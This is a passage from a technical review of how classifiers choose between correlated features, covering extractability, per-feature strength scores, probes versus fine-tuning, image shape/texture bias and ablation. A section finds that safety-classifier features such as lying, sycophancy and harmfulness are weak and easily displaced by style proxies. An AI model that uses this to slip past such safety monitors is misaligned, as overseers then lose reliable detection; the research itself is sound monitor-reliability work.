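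These correlations show that extractability ranks pairs of features in roughly the right order, but they do not measure how often a forecast about a single classifier would be correct. The 20 pairs came from only three grammatical rules. Lovering and colleagues report a correlation of 0.14 between relative extractability and average test scores for a network that used pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the language models. They did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Hermann and Lampinen had found a similar link between a feature's decodability in untrained image networks and its later use.

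Measuring extractability also requires labelled examples that contain one feature without the other. To find the MDL of a grammatical feature, Lovering and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish sentences with only the proxy from sentences with both features. A developer who has many such sentences could add them to the training data instead. The measurement is more useful to someone who can write enough of them for a test but not enough to cover all the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

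### More pretraining, rewards and prompts

A model can represent a feature long before fine-tuning tends to select it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each on 20 tasks that paired a linguistic feature with a surface one. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative ones had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two.

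Tests of one feature at a time showed that most of the models could detect both surface and linguistic features, including models with little pretraining. But in the ambiguous tasks, every model trained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public version often followed the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface one much of the time. Someone who predicted that a model would follow verb forms because it could detect them would have been wrong about most of these models.

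More pretraining also reduced the number of clarifying examples a model needed. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples contradicted the surface one. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. Whether models preferred the surface feature depended on which one it was. Most ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over any linguistic feature.

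Extractability also helps to predict what a model will do after reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded the small model GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it did not. In one task the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the proxy was the word "review" in front of the rating. When the feature and proxy always occurred together in training, models later earned more reward on prompts that separated them if the feature was relatively easy to extract. Harder features needed a larger share of training examples that contradicted the proxy: 1% for telling "film" from "movie", 5% for the rating and 50% for a count of spaces.

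The forecasts were less successful on prompts that had the goal-relevant feature without the proxy, a combination that never appeared in training. More evidence against the proxy raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task but not in most of the others. In the task with spaces, a large amount of this evidence made the reward collapse even on prompts with both features, possibly because the model had learned to always write negative text. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, but those prompts call for negative text, so this filter would remove a model that was always positive but not one that was always negative.

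Models can also pick a feature from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) compared two versions of GPT-3 on ambiguous examples. On sentence-inference and question-answering tasks, the original version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the meaning. Both versions favoured sentiment over length on reviews, and neither showed a clear preference on a set of online comments.

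### A strength for each feature

The language model that sorted Spanish code and English prose by language was part of a much larger 2026 experiment, which covered 37 text features, each with two values. Some features concern style, such as hedging or the passive voice. Others concern content, such as medical topics, lying or sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). Others are mechanical marks, such as a planted random string, text in capitals, or "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

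The 37 features make 666 pairs, and 663 of them could fill all four cells of a grid like the one for code and language. For each of these 663 pairs, the researchers trained classifiers on two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose and, separately, English code against Spanish prose. That gave 1,326 contests, all on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. Both classes drew on the same list of topics.

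The researchers scored each contest by averaging the log-odds of the answer that one feature implies over the two cells missing from training. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that a classifier gives an answer, measured in nats. Zero means even odds, 3 nats means about 20 to 1, and 8 nats means about 3,000 to 1.

When the two features are emotional tone and lying, for example, the missing cells are emotional truths and unemotional lies. One classifier labelled an emotional but accurate passage about bones "emotional" by 10.4 nats. It labelled a flat passage "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, although the passage falsely claimed that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Across these two passages, the classifier favoured tone over lying by an average of 8 nats.

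Averaging the two cells cancels any general preference for one answer. In the linear classifier from the start of the report, a positive constant $b$ favours language on Spanish prose and code on English code, so it drops out of the average and leaves $w_L - w_C$. The drawback is that a classifier with a huge $b$, which gives the same answer to everything, can score close to zero, just like one that relies about equally on the two features.

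The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its *strength*, such that the score of a contest between features $A$ and $B$ is approximately

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

This resembles the Elo system for chess, which gives each player one rating and predicts a game's result from the difference between the two players' ratings. Other researchers have given Elo scores to the goals of trained agents.

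Suppose leetspeak beats language by 4 nats and language beats code by 6. Only differences in strength matter, so we can set the strength of code to 0. Language then has a strength of 6 and leetspeak 10, so leetspeak should beat code by 10 nats. If the measured margin is 9, the forecast is right about the winner but too high by 1 nat. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the researchers used the set with the smallest total squared error, which here gives margins of 3.67, 5.67 and 9.33 nats.

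They tested the rule by leaving out each pair in turn, fitting the strengths to all the others, and predicting the missing pair.

| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner on the pair left out | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variation in margins explained | 74% | 85% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with strengths in four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

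The probe here reads the model's activity averaged over the whole passage. The forecasts got the winner wrong in about 50 of 663 pairs for fine-tuning and 23 for probes. Simpler explanations did much worse. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. A predictor that only counted words was right about 67% of the time, which is unsurprising because some features, such as language, change most of the vocabulary.

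The four other models came from three families, and the largest had 19 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B. The comparison used 100 of the pairs. A developer could therefore use strengths measured on a small model as a first forecast for a larger one, and could be more confident in that forecast for a probe than for a fine-tuned model.

The ranking also held when the researchers changed the training. With the passages in a chat format, the same feature won in 91 of 100 pairs. The researchers also trained models to behave differently on the two classes, such as cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. On pairs with a clear winner, the behaviour always followed the same feature as the classifier. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, gave nearly the same results. The strengths did not carry over cleanly to a task with six correlated features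 instead of two. This is a serious limit because real data can easily contain more than two.

Fine-tuned models also sometimes broke the rule by learning a different feature when the researchers reversed how the two features' values were paired. A model trained on confident, happy text against hedged, sad text learned mood, while one trained on confident, sad text against hedged, happy text learned confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which one a model learned. A single strength score per feature cannot describe such a pair, because it predicts that the model will learn the same feature both times. Most of these pairs had overlapping internal representations, but so did many pairs that behaved normally, and the researchers could not find out what made the difference.

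The researcher who wrote up the experiments reports that an automated AI system did most of the work and often misunderstood its instructions. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, although the researchers spot-checked that it reproduced the main figures. The researcher estimates that the overall story has around an 80% chance of being correct, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

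The biggest worry was how the passages were made. The researcher had looked at some but had not checked them extensively. Because one language model, Claude Haiku, wrote most of the text, a feature's strength may partly reflect how heavily that model expresses it. Hedging might be a much weaker feature in a cautious lawyer's writing than in Haiku's. High accuracy on the held-out pairs cannot rule this out, because the test passages came from the same source as the training passages.

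### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

A probe's choice is easier to explain than a fine-tuned model's, because the features stay fixed while the probe learns. Suppose the model's average activity on a passage is a list of numbers

$$h = m + L\,u + C\,v$$

where $m$ is a baseline, and $L$ and $C$ take the same values of +1 and −1 as in the linear classifier. The vector $u$ is how far, and in what direction, language moves the activity, and $v$ is the same for code.

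The training passages are Spanish code, centred on $m+u+v$, and English prose, centred on $m-u-v$. A simple probe draws a line between the two centres and asks which end a new passage is closer to, so it scores passages along the direction $u+v$. Spanish prose sits at $m+u-v$. Measured from the midpoint $m$, its score is

$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2$$

The terms that involve both features cancel. If language shifts the activity more than code does, Spanish prose gets a positive score and the probe groups it with the Spanish training passages. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign. For example, if the language shift $u$ has length 3 and the code shift $v$ has length 2, Spanish prose scores $9-4=5$.

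A feature's strength in a probe should grow with the square of its vector's length. Alavi derived the same measure of salience for widest-margin classifiers. The derivation explains why reversing the correlation rarely affects a probe. Training on Spanish prose against English code gives the direction $u-v$, so the score of Spanish code is $(u-v)\cdot(u+v)$, the same as before.

Real probes only approximate this, because features do not simply add up and the probe was a regularised logistic classifier, which penalises large weights. The measurements still fitted well, and even odd features such as leetspeak, capitals and the planted random string were about as strong as expected from their effect on the average activity.

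The derivation applies when both features predict the label perfectly in training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes less reliable features. Classifiers trained on a small network's representations relied equally on an easy and a hard feature when neither predicted the label well. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one, even though the network had learned both.

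Fine-tuning departs from the derivation because it changes the model's weights, so $u$ and $v$ can grow or shrink during training. Averaging activity across a passage also understates cues that occupy only a small part of it. If a planted word changes the activity at 2 positions out of 200, the average moves by a hundredth of the change at those positions, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to the word itself. The planted marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activity suggested. The researchers offered attention as a likely reason but did not establish it.

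The forecast improved when the researchers measured activity at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The size of a feature's effect there had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the average over the passage. A developer who plans to fine-tune should therefore measure features at that position. Probes trained there in three other models also recovered the fine-tuning ranking fairly well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89.

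### When the intended feature is weak

The features that developers most want a safety classifier to detect were among the weakest. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and whether the writer refers to itself as an AI all ranked near the bottom, while language and leetspeak ranked near the top. This suggests that if a developer collects examples of a model lying and most happen to be in a formal style, a classifier trained on them may well detect formality instead of lying.

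Intensifying the losing feature, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie, made fine-tuned models somewhat more likely to follow it. The feature gained an average of 3.7 nats, which reversed 58% of the near ties but not the clear defeats, where the margins were 10 to 30 nats. The same change shifted the probe by only 0.22 nats on average and reversed just one of 663 contests. The probe still classified a passage full of lies about the tides mainly by its unemotional prose.

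Model size also mattered. In Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, but they remained weak in probes.

A developer can also state in the prompt which feature the classifier should use. One prompt told the model to judge passages by how many specific figures they used, "ignoring every other property of the text". In most of the contests, naming a feature made the fine-tuned model follow it more, including when that feature had been losing. With the larger model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. The model followed some of the strongest features slightly less when they were named, perhaps because it already followed them almost every time.

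The same instruction barely affected the probe, even though the researchers placed it before the passage, where it could influence how the model processed the text. The instruction changed the model's answers but had little effect on how the model represented the passage. The prompt's wording therefore belongs among the known conditions when forecasting for a fine-tuned model, but a developer can mostly ignore it for a probe averaged over the passage.

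The researchers also tried to remove the ambiguity by adding a third cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and testing the classifier on the fourth. In the code example, they added English code with the label "code" and tested on Spanish prose. The extra cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier gave the intended answer on the fourth cell in 69% of cases.

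Correct labels on the three training cells do not determine how a classifier will label the fourth. A classifier that answers "code" whenever a passage is Spanish or contains code gets all three training cells right but mislabels Spanish prose. In the linear formula, weights of 1 and 1 with $b = 0.5$ produce this classifier. The mixed results that Cruz and colleagues found on prompts without the proxy came from the same kind of gap, since their models had also trained on three of the four combinations.

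The extra cell regularly failed when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. It hardly helped against leetspeak, which changes the whole text. A developer who knows the strengths can use the 12.7-nat threshold to judge whether a third cell is likely to be enough, although the threshold comes from the same 663 pairs and has not been tested on new ones. When the researchers added scattered counterexamples instead of a whole cell, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. Lovering et al. and Warstadt et al. reported shares, so their percentages may not apply to training sets of other sizes.

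When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave the same answer to nearly every input, with high confidence. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. A strength gap close to zero therefore suggests that the result will be unstable and that the model may give a constant answer. It does not mean that the classifier will weigh the two features equally.

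### A feature that nobody has measured

The 92.4% figure applies to new pairs of familiar features. When the researchers left out the contest between code and language, they still had results for each against about 35 other features. If a feature has been in no contests, the fit gives no estimate of its strength, so the rule makes no forecast.

The easiest remedy is to run a contest between the new feature and one whose strength has already been estimated. If the new feature loses by 4 nats to a feature with a strength of 6, its estimated strength is 2, and the developer can compare that with the strengths of the other 36 features. A few more contests would reduce the error. Each contest requires passages with every combination of the two features.

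For a probe, the derivation gives a forecast without running any contests. The developer collects passages with and without the new feature, balanced for everything else they can think of, and measures how far the average activity shifts between the two sets. For fine-tuning, the activity at the point of decision gives a rougher estimate. Its correlation of 0.85 is for the ranking of 37 features, and it could easily put two features with similar estimates in the wrong order.

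Such patterns may also be weaker for new kinds of feature. In an earlier round with 21 features, the probe and fine-tuning rankings had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.63 after the researchers added more safety features and planted marks. Anyone who had relied on the first result to forecast fine-tuning from probe strengths would have been overconfident about the added features.

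A different task provides better evidence that a measurement can work on its own. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that language models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

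Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the model's activity. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with how well the new labels generalised, at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were in the pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Recall was a worse predictor, so a model may be able to state a fact and still not generalise from it. The probe also helped predict mistakes. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, the continent that animal stood for was often one the probe had ranked highly.

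The model had only one useful relation to learn in these experiments. The results support measuring a feature before fine-tuning to see whether the model can use it, but they do not show that a model follows the more readable of two competing features.

Attempts to predict how two features interact from measurements of each one alone have had mixed results. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angle between concepts' internal directions to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would fail on, without testing the combinations first. Models combined concepts reliably when the directions were nearly at right angles and failed when the directions were close together. The predictions worked on small programming tasks, multi-step questions, and factual recall in several languages.

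*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the opposite for pairs of skills. Probe measurements of single skills did not significantly predict which new pairs would interfere in any of eight tests on two models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. A further comparison across 24 pairs gave a rank correlation of −0.16, indistinguishable from zero. With so few pairs, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, and the probes may have missed information in the models.

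## Removing cues from images shown to trained classifiers

A developer can alter the pictures given to a trained classifier and see how its answers change. Researchers have long used this approach to find out whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning a repeated surface pattern such as fur or brickwork. They have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of network, largely because some used conflict tests and others used suppression tests.

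### Why the two tests can disagree

A suppression test measures how well a model performs without a cue, whereas a conflict test shows which cue it follows. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for each category and needs more than 1 unit to recognise an object. A clear texture supplies 3 units and a clear shape 2. The classifier identifies all 100 of the following photographs correctly.

| Photographs | Number | Still right without texture | Still right without shape |
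|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture both clear | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only shape clear | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Only texture clear | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 40 |

Removing texture lowers the classifier's accuracy by 10 points and removing shape lowers it by 60, so the classifier depends more on shape. In a conflict test, both cues are clear but disagree, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and texture outweighs shape 3 to 2 every time. A developer who knew only the conflict result would expect accuracy to collapse without texture. That result depends only on which cue is stronger when both are present, while the effect of removing a cue also depends on how often each cue is available and whether the other can replace it.

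### The texture-bias experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and four networks trained on ImageNet classified pictures from 16 categories, such as cats, bottles and trucks. Both did well on greyscale photographs. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on drawings of the objects' edges. But silhouettes and drawings look very different from the photographs the networks had trained on, so the low scores might reflect the unfamiliar style as well as the missing texture.

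The researchers therefore made conflict pictures that looked more natural. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures into 1,280 pictures. All four networks had classified every original photograph and texture correctly. People saw each conflict picture for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, with instructions that favoured neither cue.

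Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture in a picture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet have a strong texture bias. They also noted that many of the pictures with conflicting shape and texture seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

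The bias toward texture was not built into the network's design. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape 81% of the time.

Other tests in the same study give some idea of how well these conflict scores predict behaviour on altered pictures. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal ImageNet pictures but only 16.4% of repainted ones. This drop fits a network that relies on texture, although repainting adds a new texture as well as removing the old one. The network trained on repainted pictures was also more accurate than the ordinary one under most types of distortion, including added noise.

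Blurring was the exception, because the network that follows shape did worse on blurred images than the ordinary one. The conflict scores gave reason to expect the opposite, since blurring removes fine texture. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the shape-following network may have done worse because the paintings had filled its training pictures with fine detail.

### How the test pictures affect the result

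Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this had affected the result. They used the same standard ResNet-50 and changed only the conflict pictures. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages they report.

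| Conflict pictures | Shape's share of answers matching either cue | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers, out of all pictures | Texture answers, out of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| Background made white | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

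The same network can appear strongly biased towards either texture or shape, depending on how much of the picture the texture covers. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the textured background, the preference for texture rose linearly. It also rose with the size of the object, probably because doubling an object's width and height quadruples the area of its texture but only doubles the length of its outline.

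The last two rows also show a problem with reporting only the first percentage. Shrinking the object from 50% to 25% raised shape's share slightly, even though the network recognised fewer shapes, because texture answers fell faster.

Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial shapes, colours and textures. The networks relied more on whichever features covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes reversed this preference. They relied less on a feature when it varied more within a category, looked more like another category's feature, or was sometimes missing. Wolff and Wolff propose a rule of thumb that preference equals signal minus noise, but they don't give units that would let a developer calculate it for ordinary photographs.

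### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues raised two further objections to the 2018 experiment. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer might partly reflect shape. People had also answered by clicking icons that showed objects' outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Researchers removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and tested 20 people and 12 networks. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduced texture while mostly preserving edges, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

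| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but little more than a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training made ResNet-50 much less vulnerable to the disruption of local shape. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people.

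The size of each loss depends on which pictures are tested. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs very confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a basic ResNet-50 kept on average only 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of categories. Zebras and corn were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape.

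The comparison between cues is also uneven. By the researchers' own measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A stronger filter might have done more damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them.

Shuffling also creates artificial lines between the tiles. To check their effect, the researchers drew these lines on pictures without moving the tiles. On an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the tiles shuffled. The lines caused about half the drop in score, although some of that may have come from interrupting the object's outline.

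The most important cue varied with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. To make the results comparable, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant accuracy on unaltered images:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

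On everyday photographs, disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of networks pretrained on ImageNet the most, while reducing texture or removing colour had little effect. Removing colour caused a large drop on most of the medical datasets, as one might expect for tasks such as identifying stained cells. Satellite networks relied more on texture than the others did, and also lost accuracy without colour. Fields and housing estates look more like repeated patterns than objects with a fixed outline. Results from everyday photographs are therefore a poor guide to how blur will affect a satellite classifier.

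Satellite-image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than those trained from scratch when texture or colour was suppressed, but they were slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape.

Some experiments hint at which cues networks fall back on when others are removed. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once in everyday photographs, pretrained networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. When shape was heavily scrambled, networks trained from scratch sometimes held up better than pretrained ones, especially on flowers. The researchers take this to mean that the networks trained from scratch made more use of texture or colour.

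### A replacement for conflict pictures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the original conflict pictures are too unclear to measure a network's preference for shape or texture. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in a sample of these pictures. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. If people cannot tell that a texture comes from a clock, a network's failure to answer "clock" doesn't show that it prefers shape.

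Their second objection is that the ratio gives the same shape score to a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. Allowing only certain answers can also distort the result. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but the test does not allow "rabbit", the network gets credit for recognising a cat.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, consists of 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. People's agreement on these images was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The network ranks all its possible answers, and its sensitivity to a cue is

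$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct answer in the ranking for image $i$. If the correct answers to three images come first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 \approx 0.58$. The preference for texture is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict pictures.

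Reporting the two sensitivities separately can reveal changes that a ratio hides. Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, which lowered their accuracy. The original conflict test showed a growing preference for shape, but sensitivity to both cues fell on the new images.

Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests for not fully accounting for fine texture and for still relying on ratios. They acknowledge that their own benchmark covers few categories, that its shapes may not capture an object's three-dimensional form or the effects of viewpoint, and that its textures may still give some impression of shape.

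The shape and texture images show different kinds of object, which is another problem for predicting how a network will perform when a cue is missing. A high texture score means that a network can recognise coral from its surface, but not that it could still recognise coral if the surface were blurred. Kim and colleagues checked their scores against the expected effects of different training methods and against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but neither check involves removing a cue from a picture that normally has it.

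### Removing a cue from inside the network

All these tests alter the picture before the network processes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead left the cue in the picture and tried to remove it from the network's internal activity. They found that a cue's influence spreads as the network processes the picture. After a certain point, removing the activity at the cue's original location barely changes the network's answer.

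Suppose the picture shows a bird on water. Wang and Lu run the network once on this picture and once on the same bird with a land background. At a chosen layer, they replace the first run's activity at the background's location with the corresponding activity from the second run. The network then processes the altered activity through its remaining layers. They repeat this separately for each layer and take two measurements.

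*Locality* is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original location. If $d_l(u)$ is the size of the difference at position $u$ in layer $l$, then

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{cue}} d_l(u)}{\sum_{\text{all } u} d_l(u)}$$

*Withdrawability* is how much of the cue's effect on the answer the replacement removes:

$$W_l = \frac{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{replaced},\,l}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{without cue}}}$$

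Here $z$ is the network's score for the answer it originally gave. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6 with the water and 2 without it. If replacing the background's activity at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, withdrawability is $(6-2.4)/(6-2) = 0.9$. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, withdrawability is 0.1. Wang and Lu say that *evidence lock-in* has occurred when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three successive layers.

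A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, were tested on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite images in which the background and an extra object both act as proxies for the label.

| Pictures | Network | Cases with lock-in | Median depth at which it began | Locality fell before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% of the way through | 84.7% |
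| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% | 82.9% |

In most cases, then, the cue's influence began to spread while its effect could still be undone from the original location. Lock-in began slightly earlier in the transformer, which can pass information between distant parts of a picture from its first layers. The rates apply only to cues that mattered to the answer, because Wang and Lu excluded cases where removing the cue from the picture lowered the score by less than 0.5, which left about half of the candidates.

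Replacing activity at random locations did not produce the same pattern. Replacing a larger area around the cue delayed lock-in but did not prevent it, so the result is not just due to the cue spreading slightly beyond its borders. In about 7% of cases, the cue's effect could still be removed at any point in the network.

A standard ViT-B/16 takes its answer from a separate summary position that does not correspond to any part of the picture. Wang and Lu never replaced the activity at that position, so their replacements were bound to lose their effect on the answer by the last layer. A ResNet-50 instead averages over all locations at the end, so if lock-in lasts until then, most of the background's effect must have moved to the locations occupied by the bird.

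The timing of lock-in also helped predict when a correction would work. Wang and Lu trained a separate module to reconstruct what the activity would have been without the cue. In 83% to 91% of cases with lock-in, the best layer for this correction came before lock-in. The best correction before lock-in gave accuracy in the worst-performing group 6 to 9 points higher than the best one after it. On UrbanCars, correcting for one cue slightly increased the influence of the other, an example of the Whac-A-Mole effect.

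In these experiments, the network has already processed the cue before it is removed, which the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, may not make clear. If the water is missing from the picture from the start, there is no influence to spread, and a frozen classifier does not carry it over from earlier pictures. Withdrawability is defined by comparison with a run in which the network never processes the original cue, and the score does fall in that run.

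Because of lock-in, deleting a cue's location at a late layer inside the network may hardly change the classifier's answer. Someone who does this to predict how the classifier would behave without the cue may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the cue.

### Forecasting accuracy when a cue is missing

If a cue will be missing in use, the best test is to remove it from the input in the way it is likely to disappear, such as by blurring photographs if the developer expects blur, or using plain backgrounds if those are expected. This recreates the situation the developer wants to forecast, whereas a conflict test adds misleading evidence that will not be present in use.

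There is some evidence that suppression results carry over between similar methods. Burgert and colleagues repeated their comparison of image types using blur instead of the smoothing filter, rotated tiles instead of shuffled ones, and scrambled colour channels instead of greyscale. The new results correlated strongly with the original ones. The main exceptions were two medical datasets, one of skin lesions and one of blood cells.

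Conflict tests have a mixed record. Wang and Lu report results on ImageNet-9, a set of pictures in nine broad categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 72.8% with backgrounds from the same category as the object, 58.7% with randomly chosen backgrounds, which usually come from the wrong category, and 60.1% with no natural background. ViT-B/16 scored 75.6%, 62.5% and 64.0% in the same order. For both models, using the random-background score to forecast accuracy without a background would have given an error of only about 1.5 points.

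A conflict test, which measures accuracy with a misleading cue, would also have been a very poor predictor of accuracy without the cue in two other cases. The probes that Park and colleagues trained on fully predictive textures did 24 points better with no texture than with a misleading one. Gemini did at least 55 points better on silent clips than on clips with the wrong soundtrack. In all these comparisons, the conflict test's forecast was too low.

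Conflict scores can also mislead a developer who is choosing between two networks. In the 2018 experiment, the network that followed shape much more often was less robust to blur. Testing both on a few hundred blurred photographs would have shown this directly.

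## Disabling parts inside a language model

Researchers can switch off part of a trained language model and see how the rest responds. Later parts often compensate for some of what was lost. If the same parts also compensated when a cue was missing from the text, a developer could look for them before the cue disappeared.

### Attention heads, layers and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. At each position, a transformer keeps a running total, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and a small network of neurons called an MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into logits. Because the outputs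 of the parts are added together, researchers can calculate how much each part contributes directly to a given logit.

*Ablation* means replacing a part's output to see what the part contributed. The replacement can be zeros, the part's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts depend on the average output staying roughly the same.

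"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer three "name mover" heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

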